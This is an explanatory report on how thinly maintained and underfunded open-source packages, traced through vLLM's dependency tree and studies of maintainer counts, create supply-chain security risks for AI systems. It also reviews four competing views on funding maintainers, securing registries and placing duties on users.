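# Underfunded open-source dependencies as a security weakness in the AI software stack

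## How AI software is assembled from packages, and how one package can harm its users

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change, usually for free. The programs that collect data for AI models, train them and serve them to users depend heavily on it. Most of it comes in packages, which are units of published software that other software can install and use. Some packages have salaried teams, but others depend on one or two people working in their spare time. A fault in such a package, or harmful code that someone slips into it, can reach every system that installs it. Few users inspect the packages they install. In *Our Software Dependency Problem*, Russ Cox (2019) observed that developers now reuse other people's code every day and that the practice goes "mostly unexamined".

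### What one installation brings in

A small team that wants to run a language model on a rented machine with graphics processors might choose vLLM, a free program that loads a model into memory and answers requests. vLLM began in a laboratory at UC Berkeley and is now widely used. PyPI Stats' *vllm* page shows about 3.2 million downloads in one month, though automated systems fetching the same file again presumably account for many of them.

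When the team types one command, an installer contacts PyPI, the main registry (a public download service) for Python packages. There it finds vLLM and a list of its dependencies, the packages vLLM needs to run. The package-index entry for version 0.21.0, vLLM (2026), lists 69 dependencies, including PyTorch, which does the heavy arithmetic, Pillow, which reads images, FastAPI, which handles web requests, and a small library that draws progress bars.

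Many of those 69 packages have lists of their own, so the installer fetches the packages on those lists too, and continues until nothing is missing. FastAPI, for instance, needs a smaller web library called Starlette. Starlette isn't on vLLM's list, and the team may never have heard of it, but it gets installed anyway. A package that is installed only because another dependency needs it is called a transitive dependency. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, counted 11,508 transitive dependencies behind 48 open-source projects.

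The installer also has to choose a version of each package. vLLM's developers tied 16 of the 69 packages to one exact version, set a minimum or a permitted range for 31, and put no limit on the other 22. When several versions are allowed, the installer usually takes the newest one it can. So unless the team keeps its own record of exact versions, installing the same version of vLLM twice, a few days apart, can put different code on the machine without anyone on the team choosing the change.

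All of this code runs with the team's authority, on a machine that might hold keys to the team's cloud storage and to a commercial model provider, along with documents that customers send in. The programmer Laurence Tratt explains in *Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?* that operating systems are good at keeping separate programs apart, but there is almost no barrier inside a single running program. Any library that vLLM loads, whether it is PyTorch or one that draws progress bars, can in principle read whatever vLLM holds in memory. Tratt had chosen 20 libraries for the software that builds his own website, but he was building 181. Trust between people fades with each introduction, as he points out, but software gives the most distant dependency the same access as the nearest.

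### How a new version reaches the registry

These versions are published on PyPI by maintainers, people with the right to accept changes to a project or publish its releases. In most projects anyone can propose a change, but only a maintainer can accept it. Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, note that the real names of contributors and maintainers are not necessarily known. Contributors, some of them anonymous, gain trust through good work and may be promoted to maintainer.

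After a maintainer approves a new version, an automated release pipeline usually tests the code, builds the files that users will download, and publishes them. To prove to the registry that it is allowed to publish, the pipeline has traditionally used a publishing token, a stored secret that lets anyone who holds it publish the package. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes stolen credentials, including such tokens, as playing a major role in recent cyber attacks. PyPI therefore offers trusted publishing, which replaces these tokens with short-lived credentials, but the source file of vLLM 0.27.1 was uploaded without it.

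### Accidental flaws and malicious releases

A package can harm its users in two ways. It may contain a vulnerability, an accidental flaw that an attacker can use. Or it may reach users as a malicious release, a published version to which someone has deliberately added harmful code. Cox, in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), calls these "distinct problems with distinct potential solutions", and good advice for one can be bad advice for the other.

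An accidental flaw found in Starlette in 2026 let outsiders get past certain access checks in programs built on it. An expert at the firm X41 D-Sec discovered it during an audit of vLLM, which depends on Starlette. The audit was managed by the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges security reviews. The maintainer fixed the flaw in Starlette 1.0.1, and OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) credits the maintainer with sparing thousands of projects the work of protecting themselves individually. However, many users did not install the update. OSTIF published fuller details because it was worried about the slow uptake, and TechRadar's *Worrying open-source security issue 'BadHost' could affect millions of AI agents* also reported that vulnerable copies remained common in working systems. Part of the difficulty is that AI tools often come bundled with their own copy of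 each library, so updating Starlette on the machine does not update the bundled copy.

Attackers can also combine flaws in different packages. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how vLLM's handling of faulty images leaked information about the server's memory. To take control of the server, an attacker could combine this leak with a separate flaw in the image and video code that vLLM relies on. vLLM 0.14.1 fixed the problem on vLLM's side. According to the project's release dates, affected versions had been available since April 2025, more than nine months earlier.

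Both flaws were accidental, and the remedy for both is to find the mistake before an attacker does, fix it, and get the fix onto users' machines. The last step is slow even when everyone is paying attention. Cox recalls that after researchers found a serious flaw in the Java library Log4j in 2021, most companies needed weeks or months to find which of their programs contained it and update them.

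When a release is malicious, the newest version is the dangerous one. The attacker doesn't have to look for vulnerable machines, because the victims' own installers fetch the code. It may run during installation, before the team starts the program. Prompt updating, which fixes the Starlette flaw, exposes the team to a malicious release sooner, and an earlier audit doesn't cover a newly uploaded file. Useful defenses are control over who can publish, a way to check the published file, and perhaps a delay before installing it. A team that has installed a malicious release has to delete the package and replace every key that the machine could reach.

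Malicious changes and accidental flaws can be hard to tell apart from the code alone. Ladisa and colleagues count the deliberate reintroduction of an old vulnerability as a malicious change, but it could look exactly like a mistake in the source code, differing only in who made it and why.

### Where trust can fail

Ladisa and colleagues reviewed 183 scientific works, along with blog posts and incident reports, on malicious code in open-source packages. They arranged the results as a tree of 107 distinct attack routes, which they linked to 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities. A follow-up, *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Martinez, 2023), raised the number of routes to 117. Some routes depend on a user choosing the wrong package, either a new one that was harmful from the start or one whose name resembles a well-known name. Most of the tree concerns the corruption of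 a legitimate package, which could have harmed the team in the example however carefully it chose.

Attackers can compromise a legitimate package through its maintainer, either by winning the maintainer's trust under a false identity or by taking over the maintainer's account or computer. Ladisa and colleagues write that even heavily used projects receive little money and few contributions, which makes their maintainers more vulnerable to manipulation, for example when they review strangers' submissions.

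A package can fail at the **source**, when a harmful change gets into the project's public code. Everyone downstream then receives the change, including cautious users who build the software themselves. Because the change is public, a reviewer has some chance of spotting it.

If the failure is in the release pipeline, the file on the registry may be compromised even though the public code is clean. This is harder to detect, particularly with languages that are compiled into machine code. A digital signature may not help. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a compromised pipeline can still produce valid signatures, since the file did come from the legitimate build system.

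An attacker who controls the **registry account** or has copied a publishing token can upload a file directly, bypassing both the source and the pipeline. Ladisa and colleagues cite earlier research which found that taking over package maintainers' accounts was the second most common method of attack, after using misleading package names.

Even a project that reviews its own code faultlessly can publish something harmful because of the **tools that its pipeline uses**. The pipeline installs its own packages for testing and building, and any of them may be compromised, as happened early in 2026 to LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to model providers. The tree of Ladisa and colleagues includes a similar route through maintainers' computers. One of its branches leads back to the root because an attack on one project may begin with a malicious package from another.

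The tree assumes an attacker who starts with no special access, so it leaves out maintainers who turn against their users. It also doesn't show how often each route succeeds. In the accompanying survey of 134 developers, 64 per cent had heard of attacks on the build, and for all but one of the main types of attack, most did not know whether they had any protection. The researchers recruited participants starting with their own professional contacts, so developers in general may well know less.

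Seventeen security experts also rated the possible safeguards. They rated having maintainers review proposed changes before accepting them as the most useful, with an average score of 4.6 out of 5. Building packages from source scored poorly, and one expert commented that it "only helps if someone scans and reviews the code". Both safeguards depend on having someone available to do the reviewing.

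### Few hands and little money

An open-source package can be thinly maintained, underfunded, or both, though discussions often treat the two weaknesses as one. A package is thinly maintained if very few people can review its changes and publish its releases, whether or not they are paid. It is underfunded if it lacks the dependable money needed to maintain it at its level of use.

A package can have all the money it needs and still be a security risk because it depends on one person. For example, a large company might pay one engineer a good salary to maintain a library that splits text into the units language models read, with nobody else able to publish a release. If a flaw were discovered while the engineer was in hospital, there would be no fix that week. If somebody stole the engineer's account, no colleague would be in a position to notice an odd release. Adding a second maintainer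 would help with both problems, but raising the engineer's salary would not.

A dozen university researchers might maintain, without pay, a library for reading scientific data files. They review one another's changes, and several of them can publish releases. Getting a harmful change past them would be fairly hard, and the project would survive the loss of any one of them. Still, no one is on call, there is no budget for an outside audit, and no one has two free weeks for the tedious job of rebuilding the release pipeline. Another volunteer would make little difference, but a grant might help a good deal.

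Both libraries are hypothetical, but in real projects the two conditions often occur together. OpenSSL, which protects much of the world's web traffic, had a handful of volunteers and one full-time developer when researchers found the accidental flaw known as Heartbleed in 2014. According to Cox, it was receiving $2,000 a year in donations, and an audit that would have caught the mistake would have cost about $100,000. The same $2,000 might have been enough for a library with forty users, so the definition of underfunding has to account for how widely a library is used.

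The size of a project's following also does not show how many people maintain it. vLLM has had more than 2,000 contributors, but that figure counts everyone who has had a change accepted by a maintainer, so it does not show how many people can review changes or publish releases. vLLM also depends on Starlette, whose maintainer was handling the 2026 flaw amid what OSTIF called "a large pile of other security reports". OSTIF asked its readers to consider a donation.

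Having too few maintainers seems to matter most for malicious releases, where a second reviewer is the natural safeguard, while lack of money seems to matter most for accidental flaws, which take paid time to find. These are only tendencies, since an overworked volunteer can miss either kind of problem.

### What attackers stand to gain from AI systems

Ladisa and colleagues observe that a package becomes more attractive to attackers as its direct and indirect user base grows. This is true of any software, but AI systems also concentrate things worth stealing. Training and serving models takes expensive computing, which a thief with a stolen cloud key may be able to use at the victim's expense. Use of a stolen key to a commercial model provider is also billed to the key's owner. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, can be very expensive to produce, yet they are stored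 in files that someone can copy. AI systems also hold training data and whatever users have typed in.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe release pipelines that hold credentials for package registries, model registries and the clusters of machines on which a company runs its services. They note that a single pipeline may build the software, publish it, export the models and deploy them. AI services can also have weaker defences than usual. In its coverage of the Starlette flaw, InfoQ (2026) reported that they often run on internal or laboratory networks without the filtering server that typically sits in front of a production system.

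Damage may also be harder to undo. An engineer who suspects tampering in ordinary software can, at least in principle, rebuild a file from its source and compare the two. Models can't be checked this way, because two runs of the same training procedure give different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that if an attacker tampered with a model through a compromised training machine, no one could prove it by retraining the model and comparing the results. Their argument is based on how these systems work, with a few incidents in support. It does not establish that attackers pick AI packages more often than other popular ones.

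Frequent updates add to the risk. vLLM put out 15 releases between 20 January and 15 May 2026, about one every eight days, and each may bring in new versions of other packages. A team that installs every release promptly has many chances to install a malicious one, but a team that waits a few months keeps running software with flaws that others have already fixed and that attackers can by then read about.

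## How far AI training and serving rest on thinly maintained libraries

The 69 packages on vLLM's list support one program. A company that trains and runs its own models needs many, including ones that gather and clean data, spread training across machines, store the finished models and monitor the running service. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, enough to take a model from raw data to answering users, and counted the packages those projects depend on.

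### Counting the packages under 48 projects

The researchers first listed the jobs that an AI system needs software to do, such as splitting text into tokens, storing a search index or scheduling a training run. They then listed candidate projects for each job, using a language model to suggest names and references. They kept a candidate only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production, and made sure every job had at least one project. Requiring this evidence probably favours projects whose users write about them, but it keeps out abandoned experiments.

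Together, the 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. The researchers used the package managers for Python, Go, Rust, Java and JavaScript to trace every further dependency of those packages, and arrived at 11,508 packages. The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on add another 309 million, or about 3.7 lines for every line in the projects an operator selects.

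Most of the selected code is not specific to AI. General infrastructure for packaging programs for deployment, collecting logs and monitoring machines makes up 51 million of the 82.6 million lines and brings in most of the transitive dependencies. A bank or an online shop would depend on much of the same software.

The total does not describe any particular company. Even an organisation that did every job on the list would be unlikely to pick these exact 48 projects, and the small team running vLLM on one rented machine would install far fewer packages. The line counts also include functions that a given system never calls. Accidental flaws in those functions often do no harm, but a malicious release can still be dangerous because its code may run during installation.

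The count is too low in another respect. For C and C++ software, Cesarano and Monperrus included only the direct dependencies listed in the build files. They also left out anything that a program loads only while running, such as graphics drivers. The count therefore omits much of the system layer, the libraries for compression, encryption, images and video that Python packages use for intensive processing. That layer includes XZ Utils, the compression library whose overstretched maintainer came to share control with an attacker.

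### Known flaws in language-model repositories

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 repositories in which developers had published the code of a large language model. The study found 482 packages that the code loads directly, 94 of which come with Python itself. A database run by the security company Snyk listed 890 known vulnerabilities for these packages.

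For each flaw, the researchers measured the time from the release of the first affected version to public disclosure. The median was 56.2 months, which they compared with 39 months in an earlier study by Mahmoud Alfadel and colleagues of 698 packages from across Python. Liu and colleagues suggest that the packages behind language models may get less scrutiny.

The comparison is weak evidence for that, because three packages account for 632 of the 890 flaws, or 71 per cent. They are TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework; Django, which is for building websites; and Ansible, which is for configuring servers. The median therefore depends heavily on the histories of these packages, and Django and Ansible have little to do with language models. The two studies also took their data at different times, and a later study can include flaws that have gone undetected for longer.

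The counts also don't show which packages are in the worst condition, because flaws come to light where people look for them. TensorFlow, which accounted for 200 of the 239 flaws disclosed in 2021, has an established organisation behind it, as do Django and Ansible. A small library may have no entries in the database simply because nobody has examined it.

The study is more informative about what happens after someone finds a flaw. Maintainers had fixed 68.9 per cent of the flaws before disclosure and fixed another 28 per cent afterwards, typically within 25 days. The 3.1 per cent that remained unfixed were in less popular projects, with a median of about 13,000 stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub), compared with 63,000 for projects whose flaws were fixed, though 13,000 is still a large following.

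Many of the model repositories had not adopted the fixes. Of 33 that specified which versions of their dependencies to install, 25 permitted at least one version with a known flaw. StarCoder, a model for writing code, required exact versions of the Transformers library and of tqdm, the progress-bar library that vLLM also uses, and both versions had known flaws. The figures may exaggerate the danger where a repository permits a range of versions, because an installer that takes the newest one can avoid those with flaws. Liu and colleagues also did not check whether the models' code ever calls the faulty functions. Still, only 9 of the 52 repositories had ever accepted a change that dealt with a vulnerability. Researchers often publish a model's code alongside a paper and then move on to other work, which would partly explain the low number.

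Updating a dependency can also break the software that uses it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected about 2.2 million discussions from AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub. They trained a classifier to find those about security and read a sample of 753. Incompatible dependencies were among the most frequent complaints. Their definition of security includes anything that threatens a system's availability, so many of these complaints probably didn't involve an attacker. But a team that expects an update to break its program has a reason to delay it, even when the update contains a security fix.

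### Who is there to publish a fix

Neither study counted maintainers. Registries record which accounts may publish each package, and Open Source Security (2025), a blog and podcast, used such data from ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source packages. About 7 million of the 11.8 million projects in the index had one maintainer. The number was unknown for another 4 million, so roughly nine in ten projects with a known number had only one maintainer.

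Most single-maintainer projects have very few users, but about half of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads in a month also had a single maintainer. The proportion fell only among the most downloaded packages. Of ten packages with over a billion downloads, one had a single maintainer.

Because downloads are an imperfect guide, npow, in *xkcd 2347*, looked instead for npm packages that are part of many programs but that few developers choose themselves. The title refers to a cartoon in which all modern digital infrastructure balances on one small project in Nebraska. To qualify, a package had to be present in more than 50,000 code repositories, and that count had to be over a thousand times the number of packages that named it as a dependency. In data from February 2026, npow found 2,244 such packages, of which 1,228 had exactly one account that could publish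 a new version. One of the 2,244, which turns ranges of numbers into search patterns, was present in 5.3 million repositories and had 171 stars.

An account is not quite the same thing as a person. Several colleagues may share one, and a second listed account may belong to someone who left years ago. The number of accounts also doesn't show whether anyone would respond to a report. Andrew Nesbitt, who runs ecosyste.ms, tried to find that out in *weekend at bernies* (2026). The analysis covered 8,606 of the most used packages from sixteen package managers, which come from 5,874 repositories. Nesbitt sorted the repositories by what had happened in each during the past year:

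- **Active:** people had regularly changed the code, or there had been a release.
- **Dormant:** there was little or no development, but someone with the right to change the code had at least dealt with an issue or a proposed change.
- **Dead:** the owner had formally archived the repository, or outsiders had written in and nobody with authority had done anything in response.
- **Unknown:** nobody had written in, so there was nothing to respond to.

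By this reckoning 48.8 per cent were active, 20.2 per cent dormant, 12.1 per cent dead and 18.9 per cent unknown. The results varied a good deal between registries. These are the figures for the five languages in which Cesarano and Monperrus followed dependencies to the end, with the percentages worked out from Nesbitt's counts:

| Registry (language) | Repositories | Active | Dormant | Dead | Unknown |
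|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 458 | 73% | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| Maven (Java) | 370 | 63% | 10% | 7% | 20% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 580 | 63% | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 1,599 | 36% | 24% | 11% | 28% |
| Go | 530 | 35% | 23% | 20% | 21% |

Python, the main language of machine learning, has the largest active share of the five. Go has the smallest, and much of the general infrastructure in the 48-project stack is written in Go, including the container software containerd and the monitoring system Prometheus. So the less well-maintained part of an AI company's software may be the infrastructure it shares with everyone else. Nesbitt suspects, however, that some of the Go repositories counted as dead have only moved and that their old addresses still work. Even an active repository may depend on one busy person.

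If someone reports a flaw in a dead repository and nobody replies, the finder will eventually publish it, and users learn of a vulnerability for which there is no fixed version. Nesbitt found 110 such published warnings across the whole set. In other cases an outsider writes a fix, but it never reaches users because the only person who can publish a release has gone. Among the dead repositories that nobody had archived, 243 had received proposed changes in the past year, none of which were accepted. Some of those proposals were security fixes. Linux distributions have long had volunteers who patch other people's software before passing it on, but PyPI and npm have no such role, and a package's name belongs to whoever registered it.

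An abandoned package can also keep users from getting a fix to a different package. Suppose it allows only version 1 of a library, and the library's developers fix a serious flaw in version 2. An installer that enforces the restriction will stay with version 1 until someone edits one line in the abandoned package.

In the dead and dormant groups combined, 1,414 packages had only one account that could publish them. Nesbitt worries more about the dormant projects, because there are more of them and 156 had only one person with the necessary rights who had been active in the past year.

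### A few hundred packages carry most of the load

In *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026) modeled 718,750 PyPI packages and the more than 2 million dependencies between them. They scored each package's maintenance from 0 to 10, based on how many code changes and how much discussion its repository had seen in the past 90 days.

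A package's impact in the model is roughly the number of packages that depend on it, directly or transitively, multiplied by how far its score could move. For a library with 150,000 dependents and a score of 2, a rise of 8 points to full activity would count for 1.2 million, and a drop to zero would count for 300,000. About 0.1 per cent of packages accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the total impact. Some of this concentration comes from the method, which counts the dependents of every package higher in the stack towards the libraries at the bottom. But a flaw would spread through the same dependencies, and a list of a few hundred packages is short enough to review by hand.

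The list of most downloaded packages would be a poor substitute. Tsakpinis and colleagues ranked packages by downloads and by a standard measure of their position in the network, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31.

The maintenance score is the weak point. In *showing our work* (2026), Nesbitt noted that the libraries which would apparently gain most from support include PyYAML, which reads configuration files, python-dateutil, which handles dates, and six, which helps code run on both old and new versions of Python. Each has between 90,000 and 200,000 dependents and a score of zero. Nesbitt regards them as finished, not abandoned, and expects the score to become less reliable still as automated accounts make neglected projects look busy. (Nesbitt has an interest here, as the study rated the choices of a fund that ecosyste.ms helps to run as the best of the three schemes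 it compared, and the post says so.)

Nesbitt is surely right that a library for handling dates can go three months without a change. But even a finished library needs someone who will answer security reports and can publish a new version, and a score of zero doesn't show whether PyYAML has such a person.

### Whether the thin part lies at the bottom

People often picture the AI software stack as wealthy companies relying on the work of a few volunteers, and they are broadly right about the companies' role in the upper layers. PyTorch began at Meta and now belongs to a foundation whose members include large technology companies. Hugging Face, also a company, develops Transformers, which many programs use to load models.

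vLLM depends directly on tqdm, a thinly maintained library. According to ecosyste.ms, tqdm had 401 million downloads from PyPI in one month of 2026, and two accounts were listed there as its maintainers. Over the project's lifetime, 141 people have contributed code, but Casper da Costa-Luis made 1,331 of the 1,822 changes, or 73 per cent. In the past year, one contributor made about two thirds of the changes. Outsiders proposed 93 changes that year, and the maintainers accepted 18.

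tqdm had released a new version less than three weeks before those figures, so it is not neglected, but it is thinly maintained by the definition used here. It is harder to say whether it is underfunded. The project accepts money through GitHub Sponsors, Tidelift and thanks.dev, and sells merchandise. PyPI's *tqdm* page names OpenAI as a featured sponsor and has an empty space for another, but it gives no amounts. OpenAI might be paying for much of da Costa-Luis's time or very little of it.

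All the maintainer counts have the same gap, since none of them records pay. Open Source Security is certain that no project with a sole maintainer has the resources it needs, but gives no income figures for any project. The claim may be true of most such projects, but a sole maintainer could be a company employee who works on the package in office hours.

Some libraries lower in the stack have many contributors. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) reports each project's bus factor, the number of people whose sudden departure would halt it, estimated as the number of authors who together made 80 per cent of all changes. GLib, a basic library beneath many Linux programs, scored 129, and gdk-pixbuf, which loads images, scored 212. By the same method tqdm would score 2. GLib clearly doesn't depend on one person, although the method overstates the bus factor of old projects because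 it counts every change ever made, and some of those 129 authors may have left long ago.

A library's depth in the dependency tree is therefore a poor guide to how many people maintain it. Its size may be a better one. The most heavily used dead projects in Nesbitt's survey were nearly all tiny npm utilities, some of them present in several million repositories. Their developers finished them and had no reason to come back. An accidental flaw is less likely to go unnoticed in forty lines of code, so the pattern is fairly reassuring about that risk. Small size doesn't protect against a malicious release, because an attacker who controls the publishing account can add any code.

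### A video decoder inside vLLM

The vLLM flaw involving faulty images shows how a serving program can inherit a weakness from the system layer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes it as affecting servers that run a model that accepts video. vLLM reads video with OpenCV, a widely used image and video library. OpenCV bundled its own copy of FFmpeg, the standard open-source software for decoding media, and Corgea's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* traces the memory error to a bundled copy of FFmpeg 5.1. The faulty part handled JPEG 2000, an image format that a team serving a language model might never knowingly use.

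Red Hat rates the combined flaw as critical on its *CVE-2026-22778* page because an attacker could take over the server without a login or any action by a user.

The list of Python packages on such a server would have included OpenCV but not FFmpeg, which was installed as compiled code inside OpenCV's file. A count that follows PyPI's lists, like that of Cesarano and Monperrus, also misses FFmpeg. Fixing the decoder also takes more steps, and a delay at any of them can delay the rest. FFmpeg's developers have to correct the code, OpenCV's have to build a new version that includes the correction, vLLM's have to require that version, and each team has to install it.

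None of this shows that FFmpeg had too few maintainers, and more money for FFmpeg would not by itself have shortened the route to a vLLM server.

### What 11,508 packages mean for the chance of an attack

Even if each package is very unlikely to go wrong, the risk adds up across thousands of them. If each of the 11,508 packages had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a malicious release in a given year, the probability of at least one such release that year would be about 11 per cent (1 − 0.99999^11,508).

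The rate is invented, and the probability depends heavily on it. At 1 in 10,000 the probability would be 68 per cent, and at 1 in a million about 1 per cent. It depends just as much on the number of packages. For the 181 libraries behind Tratt's website, the original rate gives a little under 0.2 per cent.

Treating packages' risks of compromise as independent is a bigger problem than treating them as equal. Unequal risks make little difference, because when risks are small and independent, the chance that at least one package is compromised is close to their sum. But many packages share a maintainer. Open Source Security found that the more than 4 million npm projects with a sole maintainer belonged to about 900,000 people, and in npow's search a single developer had 155 of the deeply buried packages. Anyone who takes over such an account can publish malicious versions of every package in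 it. Packages also share build tools, as the LiteLLM compromise showed, and one compromised package may give an attacker the credentials for others.

When several packages share one account, incidents are less likely but each affects more packages. If the 11,508 packages belonged to about 1,150 people with ten packages each, and each person had a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing control of their account, the probability of any incident would fall from 11 per cent to about 1 per cent, but an incident would affect ten packages at once. The average number of compromised packages per year would stay the same. In practice it would probably be higher, because an account with ten popular packages is a more tempting target than an account with one.

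A malicious release also harms only the people who install it. If the registry removes the bad version after six hours, a team that does one fresh installation a week, at a random time, has about a 4 per cent chance of doing so while the version is available. Combined with the 11 per cent, this gives the team a yearly risk of about 0.4 per cent, even if it uses all 11,508 packages. A team that installs only exact versions it has already checked would not pick up the new release, but a company whose release pipeline downloads the newest permitted versions every hour would almost certainly install it.

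## Four views on what should be fixed

People who want to reduce the risks from malicious releases and accidental flaws disagree about where to start. Some would pay maintainers, some would make publishing safer for every project, and some think the companies that use the packages should protect themselves. Others hope AI will find and fix flaws faster than people can. Few people hold only one of these views, and some of the best-known advocates hold two.

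### Pay the maintainers

Somebody has to read each security report, decide whether the flaw is real, write and test a fix, and publish it. Nadia Eghbal, in *Roads and Bridges* (2016), likened open-source code to physical infrastructure, which needs constant upkeep. More than half of US government spending on transport and water infrastructure goes to maintenance, while open-source projects that have any money mostly depend on sponsorship from software companies.

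Volunteers have to fit this work around their jobs, so some of it is delayed. In 2013 someone discovered a flaw in RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby language. The volunteers who ran the registry planned to deal with the flaw at the weekend, but somebody else found it before then and broke into the server. Dozens of developers offered to help with the repairs. According to Eghbal, none of them had the necessary experience, and none kept offering once the servers were running again. Their offers were a poor substitute for someone who already knew the system and had time set aside for it.

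The maintainer of libxml2, a library for reading XML files, has rationed security work more openly. Brockmeier (2025), in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*, reports that Nick Wellnhofer stepped down in 2021 as income from security research dried up, and returned in 2022 after Google donated $10,000. The project appears to have received only about $11,000 in total, including that donation. By May 2025 Wellnhofer, an unpaid volunteer, was spending several hours a week on security reports. Wellnhofer announced that the project would treat security issues like any other bug, making them public as soon as they were reported and fixing them when somebody had time.

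Apple, Google and Microsoft all use libxml2 and could easily fund it. Eghbal attributes the shortage of money to open-source code being a public good. Every company benefits from a safer library whether or not it contributed, so no company has much reason to pay. Users may not even know that a project is short of money. Steve Marquess, who later raised funds for OpenSSL, had assumed that its team was large and well resourced, and was shocked to learn that its one full-time developer earned a fifth of Marquess's salary. After Heartbleed, Marquess wrote that the mystery was why such a failure hadn't happened more often.

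If unpaid people ration security work, paying them should produce more of it. The programmer Poul-Henning Kamp drew that lesson from Heartbleed in *Quality Software Costs Money*, and others still draw it from newer emergencies. In October 2026, many sites went offline for a time because of serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70 per cent of websites. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), written for the digital-rights group EFF, argued that corporations should give such projects more money and more people. Quintin infers from PHP being open source that it depends on a few volunteers. That inference is hasty, since PyTorch is also open source and has large companies behind it. The argument that projects need people as well as money is stronger.

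Eghbal makes the same point: "Money alone will not fix a struggling infrastructure project." *Roads and Bridges* also suggests spreading the work among more contributors and persuading companies to let employees do some of it in working hours. The doubtful step in the argument for funding is the assumption that money will provide the right kind of hours. A grant can let an existing volunteer give up other paid work, but it can't quickly produce a second person who understands the code. Wellnhofer would gladly have trained a successor for libxml2 but found no candidates. Institutions are also more willing to pay for new features than for maintenance, according to a blog post (2025) from the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

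### Make safe publishing the default

Paying maintainers does little to protect them from phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving up login details. People who want to secure the release path start from how attackers got in. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (Valsorda, 2025) examined how attackers first gained access in 18 cases. Five began with phishing, and another five began with automated workflows that handled strangers' submissions with the project's own privileges. At least two more, and possibly five, began with stolen or exposed credentials. In two cases, or perhaps three, someone had handed control of the project to the attacker.

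The list contains only the cases Valsorda could find and leaves out packages that were harmful from the start. One of the phishing campaigns on it may have failed. Still, most of the known attack routes on it have a technical fix. Maintainers can log in with passkeys, which don't work on a fake site, and avoid the risky workflows. Valsorda considers both professional duties.

It would be simpler if registries applied security precautions, so that nobody else had to remember them. A reader commenting on *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) pointed out that users outnumber developers, and developers outnumber the people who run registries. A rule that the registry applies therefore takes less total effort than one that every developer or user has to apply separately. It also reaches projects that have neither money nor time. A volunteer who maintains one small library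 would get the same protection as PyTorch's engineers, even without following the news about phishing.

Registries and programming languages differ in how much protection they build in. Go has no publishing tokens to steal, because its tools fetch code directly from each project's repository. PyPI offers trusted publishing as an option. According to Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, npm has moved to make installation scripts opt-in, so that a package can't run code during installation unless the user agrees.

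Cal Paterson goes further in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, proposing that registries delay every new release. During the delay, scanners and willing testers could examine the files. The registry would also notify all the project's maintainers of the release, so a maintainer who had not made it would know at once that something was wrong. Stolen credentials would be less useful because a thief could no longer use them to reach users within minutes.

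The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, has pressed for better-protected registries. It signed an open letter, the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), with the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, and several other registry operators. The signatories listed what users now expect of a registry, including publishing that is "verifiable, signed, and immutable". They wrote that all of this takes staff, computing power and emergency support, yet most organisations that benefit pay nothing. A follow-up, OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), describes registries as the work of a small number of staff and volunteers, so the release path also has a maintenance problem.

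Some maintainers resent the whole approach. OpenSSF publishes Scorecards, automated ratings of how well a project follows recommended security practices, and Wellnhofer called them an attempt by big technology companies to "guilt trip" maintainers into working for free. That complaint is fair when volunteers are expected to complete someone else's checklist. It applies less to defaults that work without the maintainer's help, though switching a project to a new publishing method usually takes at least an afternoon.

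Even a perfect release process would have let the Starlette flaw through, because the right maintainer published the file from the right source. It might also do little to stop an attacker whom a tired maintainer has properly made a co-maintainer. Valsorda traces such handovers to the old problem of sustaining open-source maintenance, which is again a question of time and money.

### Put the duty on users

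In *I am not a supplier*, the software developer Thomas Depierre (2022) rejects an assumption behind much of this discussion, that volunteers who publish libraries have a supplier's duties to everyone who uses their code. The term "software supply chain" implies that these volunteers are like a firm that makes bolts for a car manufacturer. But the manufacturer pays that firm, negotiates terms with it and may inspect its factory, while the volunteer has signed no contract and received no money. Nearly every open-source licence also states that the software comes "as is", with no warranty and no liability for its authors. Depierre concludes that the risk belongs to whoever chose to use the code: "The fact you made your product depend on it is your responsibility."

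David A. Wheeler of the Linux Foundation responded to the objection by looking for an alternative to "supplier", and chose "source". Wheeler notes that a lake can be a source of water without being called a water supplier. The comparison fits Depierre's argument, since a company that pumps water from a lake has to test and treat it before selling it.

Schneier complained in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and none took the time to review it. Some maintainers now warn such companies against using their code. Wellnhofer wrote in a notice added to libxml2, reproduced by OSnews, that it is "foolish to use this software to process untrusted data". Mike Hoye has proposed standard maintenance terms that projects could publish alongside their code, stating that "access to code is no promise of access to people". The terms would make it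 easier for a maintainer to tell a large company that a fix must wait until after a holiday.

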